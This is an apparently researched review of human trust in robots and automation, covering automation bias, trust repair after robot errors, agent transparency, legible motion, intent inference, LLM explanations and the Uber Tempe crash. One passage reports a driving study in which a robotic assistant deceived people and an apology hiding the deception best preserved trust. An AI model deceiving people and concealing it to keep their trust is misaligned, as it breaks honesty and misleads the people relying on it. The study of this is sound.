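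*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt to make experiments more immersive than those on a screen and less difficult than a staged fire. It overstates the evidence when it treats the tendency to overtrust evacuation robots as definitely demonstrated. The 2016 experiment shows that people sometimes follow a robot they have good reason to doubt, but the later figures suggest that how often they do so depends heavily on the robot's behaviour, other people and the setting.

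### Automation bias

Overreliance often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

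*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to flag, and whether they follow the aid when it is wrong. Students in a simulated flight task had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Some also had an aid that told them when to respond. Everyone could see the gauges, which were always right, so nobody needed the aid to do the task.

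When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. This is good evidence that the aid caused the difference, because the groups saw the same gauges and differed only in whether they had the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time.

An aid that makes people less watchful can still be worth having. Suppose an astronaut would catch 97% of faults alone, but with an aid would catch every fault it reports and 59% of those it misses.

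- If the aid reports 98% of faults, together they catch 98% + 0.59 × 2%, or about 99%.
- If it reports 90%, together they catch 90% + 0.59 × 10%, or about 96%, which is worse than the astronaut alone.

On these assumptions, the aid must report about 93% of faults to do more good than harm. A designer who tested only the aid might accept 90%, which is too low. The faults it missed would also probably be ones that nobody had anticipated, and a crew most needs to watch the gauges for those.

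Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that professional pilots in a flight simulator also made omission and commission errors, so training helps less than one might hope. Astronauts may still differ from students, because they have trained for years and their lives depend on their instruments. Both this experiment and the one with students lasted only hours, so neither shows whether a crew that has lived with a system for a year becomes more watchful because it has learned the system's weaknesses, or less watchful because almost nothing has gone wrong.

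### When a machine makes its mistakes

People can trust two machines very differently even when both make the same number of errors, partly because of when the errors happen. Desai and colleagues (2013) had people guide a robot around a course, switching as they liked between steering it themselves and letting it drive. They lowered the robot's reliability at different points in the run and asked people repeatedly whether their trust had gone up or down. Early failures reduced trust the most, but much of this loss did not show up in a questionnaire at the end of the run, so studies that measure trust only once may underestimate the effect of early failures.

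A robot could make a bad start with a crew if it spends its first week failing because its software still needs adjusting to weightlessness. The astronauts might then avoid it for months after engineers have fixed the problem. Testing and adjusting the robot before it works with the crew would let them judge it more fairly, but they would see less of how it fails.

People lose more trust in a machine when it fails at tasks they find easy than when it fails at hard ones. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with the help of an imperfect aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult ones, disagreed with it more, and performed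 worse overall.

A task that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine. People understandably lose trust in a machine that fails at something simple, since they would normally doubt a colleague who did the same. But a robot might mistake a floating glove for a tool bag because of the lighting and still be better than anyone on board at noticing a slow fall in tank pressure. The mistake about the glove is little evidence of how well the robot monitors the tank, so the crew would do better to check its record on pressure readings. An experiment has to give participants that record, though, and a new machine may not have one.

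### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a mistake, a robot can try to win back trust by apologising, explaining what went wrong, promising to do better or denying that it was at fault. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) compared several of these messages in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room, and then an emergency began.

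In some versions the robot apologised for taking so long or promised to be a better guide next time. In others it blamed its own camera or the map its programmers had given it, or gave a new reason for following it, such as "The other exit is blocked." Each kind of message could restore trust if the robot used it when asking the person to follow it again, but not if it used it immediately after the mistake.

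In one comparison in Wagner's slides, about 23% of people trusted the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. With a shorter survey, the figures were 33% and 58%. The shorter survey presumably left the early message fresher in people's minds when they had to choose, but it would have left the mistake fresher too. Either could explain part of the change, and the slides don't show which one people were remembering.

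Other research gives the opposite advice on timing. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, summarise a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found that apologies tend to work better soon after a mistake. The conflict may arise partly because researchers measure different things. An immediate apology could improve people's questionnaire ratings of a robot but have little effect on which door they choose several minutes later. The review also found that explanations worked less well after severe mistakes and that promises alone had inconsistent effects. Webb and Hunt conclude that no method has proved superior, so a single effect size for "apology" would be misleading.

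Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that violated their trust several times and followed each violation with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, including its ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, while denials were consistently the least effective.

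An apology is not evidence that a robot has become better at its task, so it makes sense that trust in its ability is hard to restore with words. In the evacuation study, the message "The other exit is blocked" gives a person a reason to follow the robot now, provided it is true. A repaired camera is also relevant, but a promise alone gives her nothing to check. If the promise persuades her to follow a robot that is just as likely to get lost as before, it has replaced justified doubt with overtrust.

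Dishonest messages can also help preserve trust. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a simulated driving experiment in which a robotic assistant deceived people about the situation and then apologised. An apology that did not admit to deliberate deception limited the damage to trust best. A designer who chose messages only by how much trust they restored would therefore choose that apology.

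When trust recovers after an apology, the apology may not be the cause. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Delft, Guo (2026) had people assemble blocks with guidance from either a humanlike robot or a person secretly working for the researcher. The partner gave correct guidance in the first round and made a mistake in the second. It then apologised, explained, promised to improve and got the third round right, so any recovery in trust could have come from the correct guidance instead.

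Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the human partner, but it fell less after the mistake and returned to its starting level. Trust in the human partner did not fully recover. This goes against the common idea that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. However, every participant received the apology, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the apology and how much from the successful third round. In the Beta model, one success after a failure would raise trust even without an apology.

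### Enough trust for the task

Much of this research treats the level of trust before a robot's mistake as the target. That level may have been too high, in which case the crew benefits from trusting the robot less. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues point out in *Overtrusting robots* that little research exists on what happens when people trust robots too much.

Webb and Hunt propose aiming instead for "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task at hand. The amount of trust needed changes during a mission even if the robot does nothing wrong. A person may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it choose between searching for a gas leak and helping an injured person. If trust falls short, the robot can try to raise it, for example by apologising or explaining itself, or the team can reduce the trust required by giving a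 person more control.

The second option is the more useful addition. Suppose a robot arm has to move a fuel cell past a window, and the astronaut in charge is unwilling to leave the whole movement to it. A robot designed to repair trust would try to reassure her. Under Webb and Hunt's proposal, she could instead let the arm carry the cell across the open part of the cabin and steer it past the window herself, so the work would get done without anyone having to persuade her.

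They recommend that teams decide before a mission who should take control and when. For instance, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand over control or have it taken away. During the mission, software would estimate people's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in them, and respond when either fell too low. The plan also includes "dampening" trust by warning people when a task may be too hard for the robot.

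Friendly messages could raise a team's trust to the level a task needs even if the robot is bad at the task, so the trust would be sufficient but undeserved. Dampening is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone knows the robot's weaknesses. The framework as a whole is a proposal that no experiment has yet tested. Webb and Hunt also accept that a team assembled in an emergency would have to skip many of the steps. A Mars crew would have years to prepare, so it is a better candidate than most teams for the full version.

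### When questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Many of these findings depend on whether researchers asked people about their trust or watched what they did, and people's answers often don't match their behavior. In Booth and colleagues' dormitory study, for example, 15 students said in interviews afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in anyway.

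Salem and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap between people's ratings and their behaviour in a house where a robot looked after visitors. People rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but they were about as likely to carry out its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice onto a plant. Their compliance depended more on whether the result could be undone. They may have complied out of curiosity or politeness as much as trust.

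People's accounts of their own actions are also unreliable. Wagner writes that in simulated evacuations, these accounts often conflict with recordings of participants' movements. Some people start towards the robot's exit and then turn to follow the crowd. A count of who reached which door would miss that change of mind, and the person's own account might too.

Surveys of trust can be unreliable, partly because of their wording. Webb and Hunt cite research by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues in which people understood the same words differently and found some items ambiguous when applied to a robot. Surveys also interrupt the work, so Webb and Hunt would use them before a mission but not during one, when people may be in the middle of a dangerous task.

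Researchers have looked for signs of trust that they can observe without questioning people. In an experiment with 22 people, Webb and co-authors had each participant search a large room with two robots, and in one condition deliberately interrupted communication. Trust scores on questionnaires fell less among people whose movements stayed more closely in step with those of the robot they used most. One participant complained that in a real gas leak the robot's silence would have been fatal. The researchers suspect that lost trust made people coordinate less well, but it's also possible that poor coordination reduced their trust.

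Measuring trust from eye movements has a similar limitation. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, trained software to recognise overtrust and undertrust from where people looked while supervising an automated alarm system. They had usable data from only ten people, and they trained the software on questionnaire scores, so it would learn to reproduce any misleading answers.

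In future experiments, Webb and Hunt plan to measure reliance more directly by letting people choose whether to delegate part of a task to the robot or do it themselves. This would record a decision that affects the work, but it would still measure reliance, so researchers would also have to ask people why they made each choice. In Guo's block-building study, even the questionnaire answers changed in different ways. People's opinion of the robot's goodwill rose over the three rounds and moved closer to their opinion of the human partner, but the gap in their willingness to rely on the two widened again at the end.

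## Experiments on showing what a robot intends and reading what a person intends

In most experiments on reliance, people had to judge a machine from its record. A machine can also show people what it is about to do and why, so that they can decide in each case whether to step in. Transparency is what a machine shows people of its state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. A robot's movement can show some of this too. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can tell a robot's goal from its movement.

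### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorted what a machine can show into three levels:

- **Level 1** is what the machine is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- **Level 2** is why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

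Suppose a spacecraft's software recommends closing a valve. A level 1 message is "Close valve 4." Level 2 adds "Pressure in the line is falling faster than normal use explains." Level 3 adds "There is an 80% chance that this stops a leak, but the laboratory will lose cooling for an hour." An astronaut who knows that a crewmate has just started drawing from the line can reject the advice if she sees the reason for it, which the level 1 message leaves out.

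The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive a situation, understand it and then predict what comes next. Each step in her theory depends on the one before, but Chen, Procci and colleagues allow a display to skip a level. Someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

They also don't expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less. A good display makes people more likely to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice, so an experiment has to include both.

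### Experiments that added one level at a time

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second. In three of every eight missions, its recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

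The first two columns of figures below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. The last column is derived from those two.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
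| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plan did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 63% of the time. Seeing reasons helped them both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding the agent's uncertainty barely changed how often people accepted right advice, but it made them much better at rejecting wrong advice. A note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" probably helps because it shows people where to look for a mistake. Neither workload nor response time increased.

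More information can also make decisions worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old that information was.

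| What the group saw | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason cut the acceptance of wrong advice by about two thirds, and adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation more ambiguous. Fog reported four hours ago may have cleared, and the agent did not indicate how much the delay mattered.

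The group that made the best decisions also trusted the agent least, although the difference in trust was statistically significant only when compared with the group that saw the report's age. The lower trust was arguably appropriate, because the agent was wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would have picked the one that showed the report's age.

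In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. Reasons may matter less to people who can compare the routes themselves.

Bhaskara's review covers five studies of this kind. The three that measured workload found no effect. Three measured response time, which rose in only one experiment. However, Wright's groups had only 20 people each, too few to rule out a modest increase in workload. The results on uncertainty conflict. Telling people what the agent was unsure of raised trust in Mercado's study, but in a 2016 study by Selkowitz and co-authors, trust and understanding were highest when the display showed predicted results without the uncertainty.

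One response is to let software decide how much to show. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people searched simulated buildings as fast as they could, while a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost a further 20 seconds. Light armour is therefore faster on average only when the chance of gunmen is below 20%. If a robot reports "no gunmen", people can't tell whether it puts the chance at 2% or 30%, but a bar showing the level of danger lets them judge for themselves whether the chance is below 20%.

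The software estimated people's trust from whether they followed its advice and their workload from how fast they responded, then used both estimates to adjust how much the display showed. Akash and colleagues conclude that varying transparency like this can optimise the team's performance. But software that controls the display can leave out information that would have led someone to overrule it. A crew could guard against this by keeping the full display available on demand.

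### Legible and predictable motion

Someone working with both hands can't keep reading a display, but she can see a robot move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties of movement that engineers had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer expects if she already knows the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. When two objects are close together, a straight line towards one is the most predictable path, but for much of the way it is almost as consistent with the robot heading for the other.

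Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. For each possible goal, she asks how much of a detour the robot must be making if that is where it is going:

detour to *G* = cost of the path so far + cost of the best route from here to *G* − cost of the best route from the start to *G*

Each goal gets a score of e^(−detour). If all the goals seemed equally likely at first, the probability of a goal is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) measures cost simply as the length of the path. The legibility of a whole movement lasting time *T* is then a weighted average:

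legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Both integrals run from 0 to *T*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early in the movement, because a correct guess is more useful while there is still time to act on it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*. The robot starts with an ordinary path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score.

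Suppose a robot has to reach the left-hand one of two worksites, which are 8 metres ahead and 4 metres apart. It could fly straight there, or it could head further left until halfway there and then turn in towards the worksite. The table shows how probable a destination the left worksite seems to an observer who follows the model.

| Path | Length | A quarter of the way across | Halfway across |
|---|---|---|---|
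| Straight | 8.2 m | 58% | 71% |
| Bent 1.4 m to the left | 8.7 m | 68% | 87% |
| Bent 5 m to the left | 12.9 m | 85% | 96% |

The moderate bend makes the goal much clearer for less than half a metre of extra travel. The large bend scores even higher on the formula, but a person would probably wonder whether the robot was going somewhere else or had broken down. The formula can't represent that doubt because it compares only the goals on its list.

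In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how far the path could stray from what an observer would expect. In their experiments with people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made the motion significantly more legible. When the exaggeration went beyond the limit, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. The earlier paper's experiments also supported its main prediction, that making a movement more legible can make it less predictable.

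In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. The results suggest that both improve the team's performance and people's trust and comfort. Which kind is better depends on what the person already knows. If an astronaut has just asked for a wrench, the robot should bring it by the direct route, because she knows the goal and a bend would only puzzle her. The bend is useful if the robot has chosen by itself which of two worksites to visit.

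All of this depends on the robot's model of the observer. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly built these models by hand, and describes one approach that scores a path from the person's viewpoint and accounts for objects that block her view. *Legibot* (2024) plans motion for service robots and represents an observer by her position on the floor and the direction she faces. This is reasonable in a restaurant but leaves out much of what matters in weightlessness.

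### Lights, flight paths and augmented reality

Flying robots usually have no face or arms to signal with. In *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers* (2014), Daniel Szafir, Bilge Mutlu and Terrence Fong instead altered the shape and speed of a robot's flight, following principles of natural motion. People preferred working with the robot that flew this way and felt safer around it.

*Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (2015) tested four patterns of lights on a robot, designed to show where it would go next. One pattern imitated a car's indicator and another imitated a gaze. Participants predicted the robot's movement significantly faster and more accurately with three of the four patterns than with no signal.

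Augmented reality overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the world, so the robot itself does not need to carry signals. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) tested four designs with people who shared a workspace with a flying robot. One drew the robot's planned route in the air, another showed an arrow moving ahead of it, a third turned the robot into a large virtual eye, and the last added a small map showing where it was. Several designs helped people work more efficiently than when they had only the robot's orientation to go by. The designs that made the robot's intentions clearest did not necessarily make it seem most like a teammate.

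These experiments show that people can learn such signals quickly. They took place indoors, where everyone shared the same sense of which way was up, and they don't show whether people would still attend to the signals after months of seeing them.

### A tool-carrying robot beside an astronaut

The robot toolbox in Bevilacqua's example has to show a spacewalking astronaut where it will move next and whether it is still holding a tool. She needs both immediately, so they should appear on the robot or in her view of it. The reasons for its actions can come by radio when she asks. The crewmate supervising from inside has more time and a larger screen, so the full set of reasons and uncertainties is better sent there.

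An indicator that means "left" would confuse an astronaut, because her left may be the robot's right if they are floating at different angles. A lamp on the side of the robot facing its direction of travel means the same thing at any angle. But she may not be able to see that side, and direct sunlight could wash out the lamp. Showing the robot's route inside her visor would avoid both problems, provided her suit had such a display and tracked her head position accurately.

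A legible path can also fail because of where the astronaut is. If she floats to one side, so that the two worksites line up one behind the other, the bend to the left looks like only a small change in the robot's distance. In weightlessness, the robot can also approach from above or below, which may separate the two worksites in her view. A second astronaut at another angle may see something different. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) studies how to plan one movement for several observers.

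The efficient path may not be the one she expects, either. In low Earth orbit, a robot that coasts for a minute at 10 centimetres a second can end up about 40 centimetres off a straight line as seen from the spacecraft, because both are orbiting the Earth. She might read this drift as a deliberate turn. The drift almost vanishes on the way to Mars, but in both places the robot uses fuel for every turn and none to coast, so path length is a poor measure of efficiency. A planner that measured fuel instead would also have to check that she expects the robot to save fuel.

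### Displays on driverless cars

Driverless cars pose a similar problem, because a pedestrian often looks at the driver before stepping into the road, and a driverless car may have nobody to look at. Carmakers and researchers have proposed lights or messages on the outside of the car to show that it will stop.

Such displays work well enough that some people follow them even when the displays are wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a simulator that projects a street around them. The display normally lit up only when the car was going to give way. In two of the trials, it lit up but the car kept coming. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road.

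The participants were in no real danger, so some may have been less careful than they would be in a street. They had also just seen the display give correct information many times, which would lead anyone to rely on it. They could still see the car moving, but the display had given them a reason to pay less attention to its movement. After the failure, their trust fell and they rated the risk as high.

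An astronaut who has worked beside the toolbox for a month would be in the same position as these pedestrians. Engineers can reduce the danger by making the lamp depend on what the thrusters are doing as well as on the planned route, so that a fault in the plan doesn't produce a false signal. They can also turn the lamp off when the thrusters and the route don't match, though the astronaut would then have to learn that no light means "unsure" rather than "staying still".

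### How robots read people's intentions

A robot that could tell what a person was about to do would need fewer instructions. Gaze is one of the best clues, since people tend to look at an object before they ask or reach for it. In *Using Gaze Patterns to Predict Task Intent in Collaboration* (2015), Huang, Andrist and colleagues recorded pairs of people making sandwiches, with one asking the other for ingredients. Software that used only the gaze of the person asking predicted the requested ingredient correctly 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the spoken request.

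Whether a robot should act on such a prediction depends on how hard a mistake is to undo. Acting early saves 1.8 seconds when the prediction is right, which is 76% of the time, so it saves about 1.4 seconds on average. The other 24% of the time, the robot brings the wrong thing, so it does better to wait if each mistake wastes more than about 5.7 seconds. Picking up the wrong jar in a kitchen might waste less than that, but flying the wrong tool across a worksite would waste far more. An astronaut's helmet also hides her eyes from the robot, and she turns to look at things for many reasons besides wanting them.

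A robot can also use the legibility model to infer a person's goal from their movement. It can list the places the person's hand might be going and calculate which of them would make the hand's path so far most efficient. This should work less well in weightlessness. Someone walking keeps steering with every step, but an astronaut who has pushed off from a handrail drifts in a line until she touches something, so her movement gives the robot hardly any new evidence on the way. If she pushed off badly, her path points to somewhere she didn't intend to go.

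People also reveal what they want when they correct a robot. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* treats the moment of a correction as evidence about the person's goal. If an astronaut takes over just as the toolbox's path bends left, she may want it at the right-hand worksite, or she may only dislike the bend. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that people give more informative feedback when a robot's motion is legible. This makes sense, because someone who can tell early where a robot is going can object while it is still clear which mistake they mean.

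Speech seems the most direct clue to what a person intends, but software has to recognise the words before it can interpret them. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems are probably much more accurate, but an international crew should still test its software on every member's accent, over the suit radio. Even when the software gets the words right, the meaning may be unclear. A person who says "Not that one" is telling the robot to stop, but not which tool to bring.

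These failure rates come from different tasks with different numbers of possible answers, so they don't show that gaze is a better clue than speech. A robot can also combine clues. If the astronaut looks at the wrench, moves her hand towards it and says "that one", the robot has much better grounds for acting than any one clue would give it, unless the same problem has made all three unreliable.

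Other researchers try to detect a person's condition instead of her intention. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined body signals with behaviour to classify operators' mental workload, so that a machine could offer help when they were struggling. Knowing that an astronaut is overloaded might help a robot interpret a long pause before she answers, though it wouldn't reveal which tool she wants.

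Robots will sometimes misread people, so people need to see what a robot has inferred about them before it acts. Bhaskara describes a 2013 proposal by Joseph Lyons that a robot should show what it believes about the person it works with, as well as what it is doing. If a toolbox inferred that someone wanted the wrench, for example, it could light the wrench's slot and wait a moment before opening it. The person would wait an extra second for the wrench, but could stop an unwanted one from floating out.

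### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

The most serious objection to transparency is that explanations can persuade people even when the advice is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

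Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. Over 1,000 recommendations, they accept 90 more that are right and 10 more that are wrong. The explanation does more good than harm unless accepting wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as accepting right advice does good, which could easily be the case if the advice is about a valve that opens to space.

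This seems to contradict the convoy experiment, in which reasons made people much better at rejecting wrong advice. The results probably differ because participants in the convoy experiment could compare the agent's reasons with messages from a commander. A language model's explanation comes from the same system as its answer and can be wrong in the same way. Sources and contradictions may help because they give people another way to judge the answer.

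The same distinction applies to the software that recommends closing valve 4. An astronaut can check "Pressure in the line is falling" on a gauge. If the software adds that "this pattern usually means a leak", the advice sounds better supported, but she has no way to test that claim. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that explanations describing a situation helped people more than explanations prescribing what to do, as one would expect if people use explanations to check advice.

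Seeing a machine make errors may not correct the problem quickly. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and found no consistent benefit from explanations. In one of the six, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and co-authors, people's stated trust fell modestly after the AI made errors, and their reliance on it fell even less. No other study in the review deliberately introduced errors, so the evidence about how people learn from them is thin.

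An adviser can also state how confident it is. In Mercado's study, knowing the agent's uncertainty helped people most in rejecting wrong advice. But a language model's wording may not match its chance of being right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers after reading the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

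That remedy works only if the model's internal confidence is accurate. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is "90% sure", an honest report of its confidence will still mislead. A crew could record the adviser's stated confidence and how often it turned out to be right, but a fault that happens only once in a mission would give them too little data to judge by.

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people. In one design, participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. In others, they had to wait for the recommendation or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it.

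Deciding before seeing the software's answer would suit many tasks on a long mission. An astronaut who writes down her own diagnosis of a failing pump before she opens the software's keeps her skills in practice. If the two diagnoses differ, she also knows that one of them needs checking. The method takes time, so a crew would have to drop it in an emergency such as a cabin filling with smoke. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so over a two-year mission, a crew that can change its own software settings might well turn the requirement off.

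## Accident and incident reports from aircraft, cars and AI agents

Most laboratory experiments last an hour or two, and nobody gets badly hurt if a participant wrongly relies on a machine. Accident investigators study people who relied on a machine when lives were at stake, sometimes after months of working with it. They can often reconstruct, to within a fraction of a second, what the machine detected and what the person was doing. They can also find out what the company responsible for the machine knew, which experiments leave out.

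### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had records from the car's sensors and video of the employee's face.

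The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it still had plenty of room to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | None, or along the next lane |
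| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. Each change erased the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

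The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second, to prevent violent braking at false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car still could not avoid her within Uber's braking limit. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow down gradually in that situation, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

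The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a machine rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. This explanation is plausible, but a video of where she looked can't establish how much she trusted the car. She may have trusted it completely, or she may have been bored and knowingly taken a risk.

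About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was handing over control, and she took the wheel within 3 seconds. This suggests that her trust may have been narrower, and that she was relying on the car to alert her when she had to take over. The students who missed events that their computer aid had failed to report made much the same mistake.

### The safeguards that Uber had removed

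The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

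About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Previously, one had watched the road while the other took notes. After installing a tablet that made notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one operator. Supervisors could have used video to check whether operators were watching the road, but they told investigators that they rarely did. Uber had given the operator in the crash a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

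The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. One could reasonably reverse that order, because Uber had built a car that could be safe only if someone monitored it for hours at a time, and the NTSB itself writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A different operator might well have become inattentive too.

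Tempe was therefore also a case of too much trust in a person. The software delayed braking so that the operator could act, but it did not estimate how likely she was to do so. The camera facing her recorded her looking down, but it was not connected to the brakes. In effect, Uber had set the car's artificial trust in its operator high and given the car no way to change it in response to evidence.

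When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and could brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

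### Cars that monitor their drivers

Many cars now have a similar system to monitor the driver, probably the most widespread case of a machine assessing whether a person is fit for a task. Some systems infer attention from small movements of the steering wheel, while others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Both measure attention only indirectly. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or look at the road while thinking about something else.

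After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a driver relied too much on a partly automated car, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. The technical rules require the warning when a driver looks down for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres per hour, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds.

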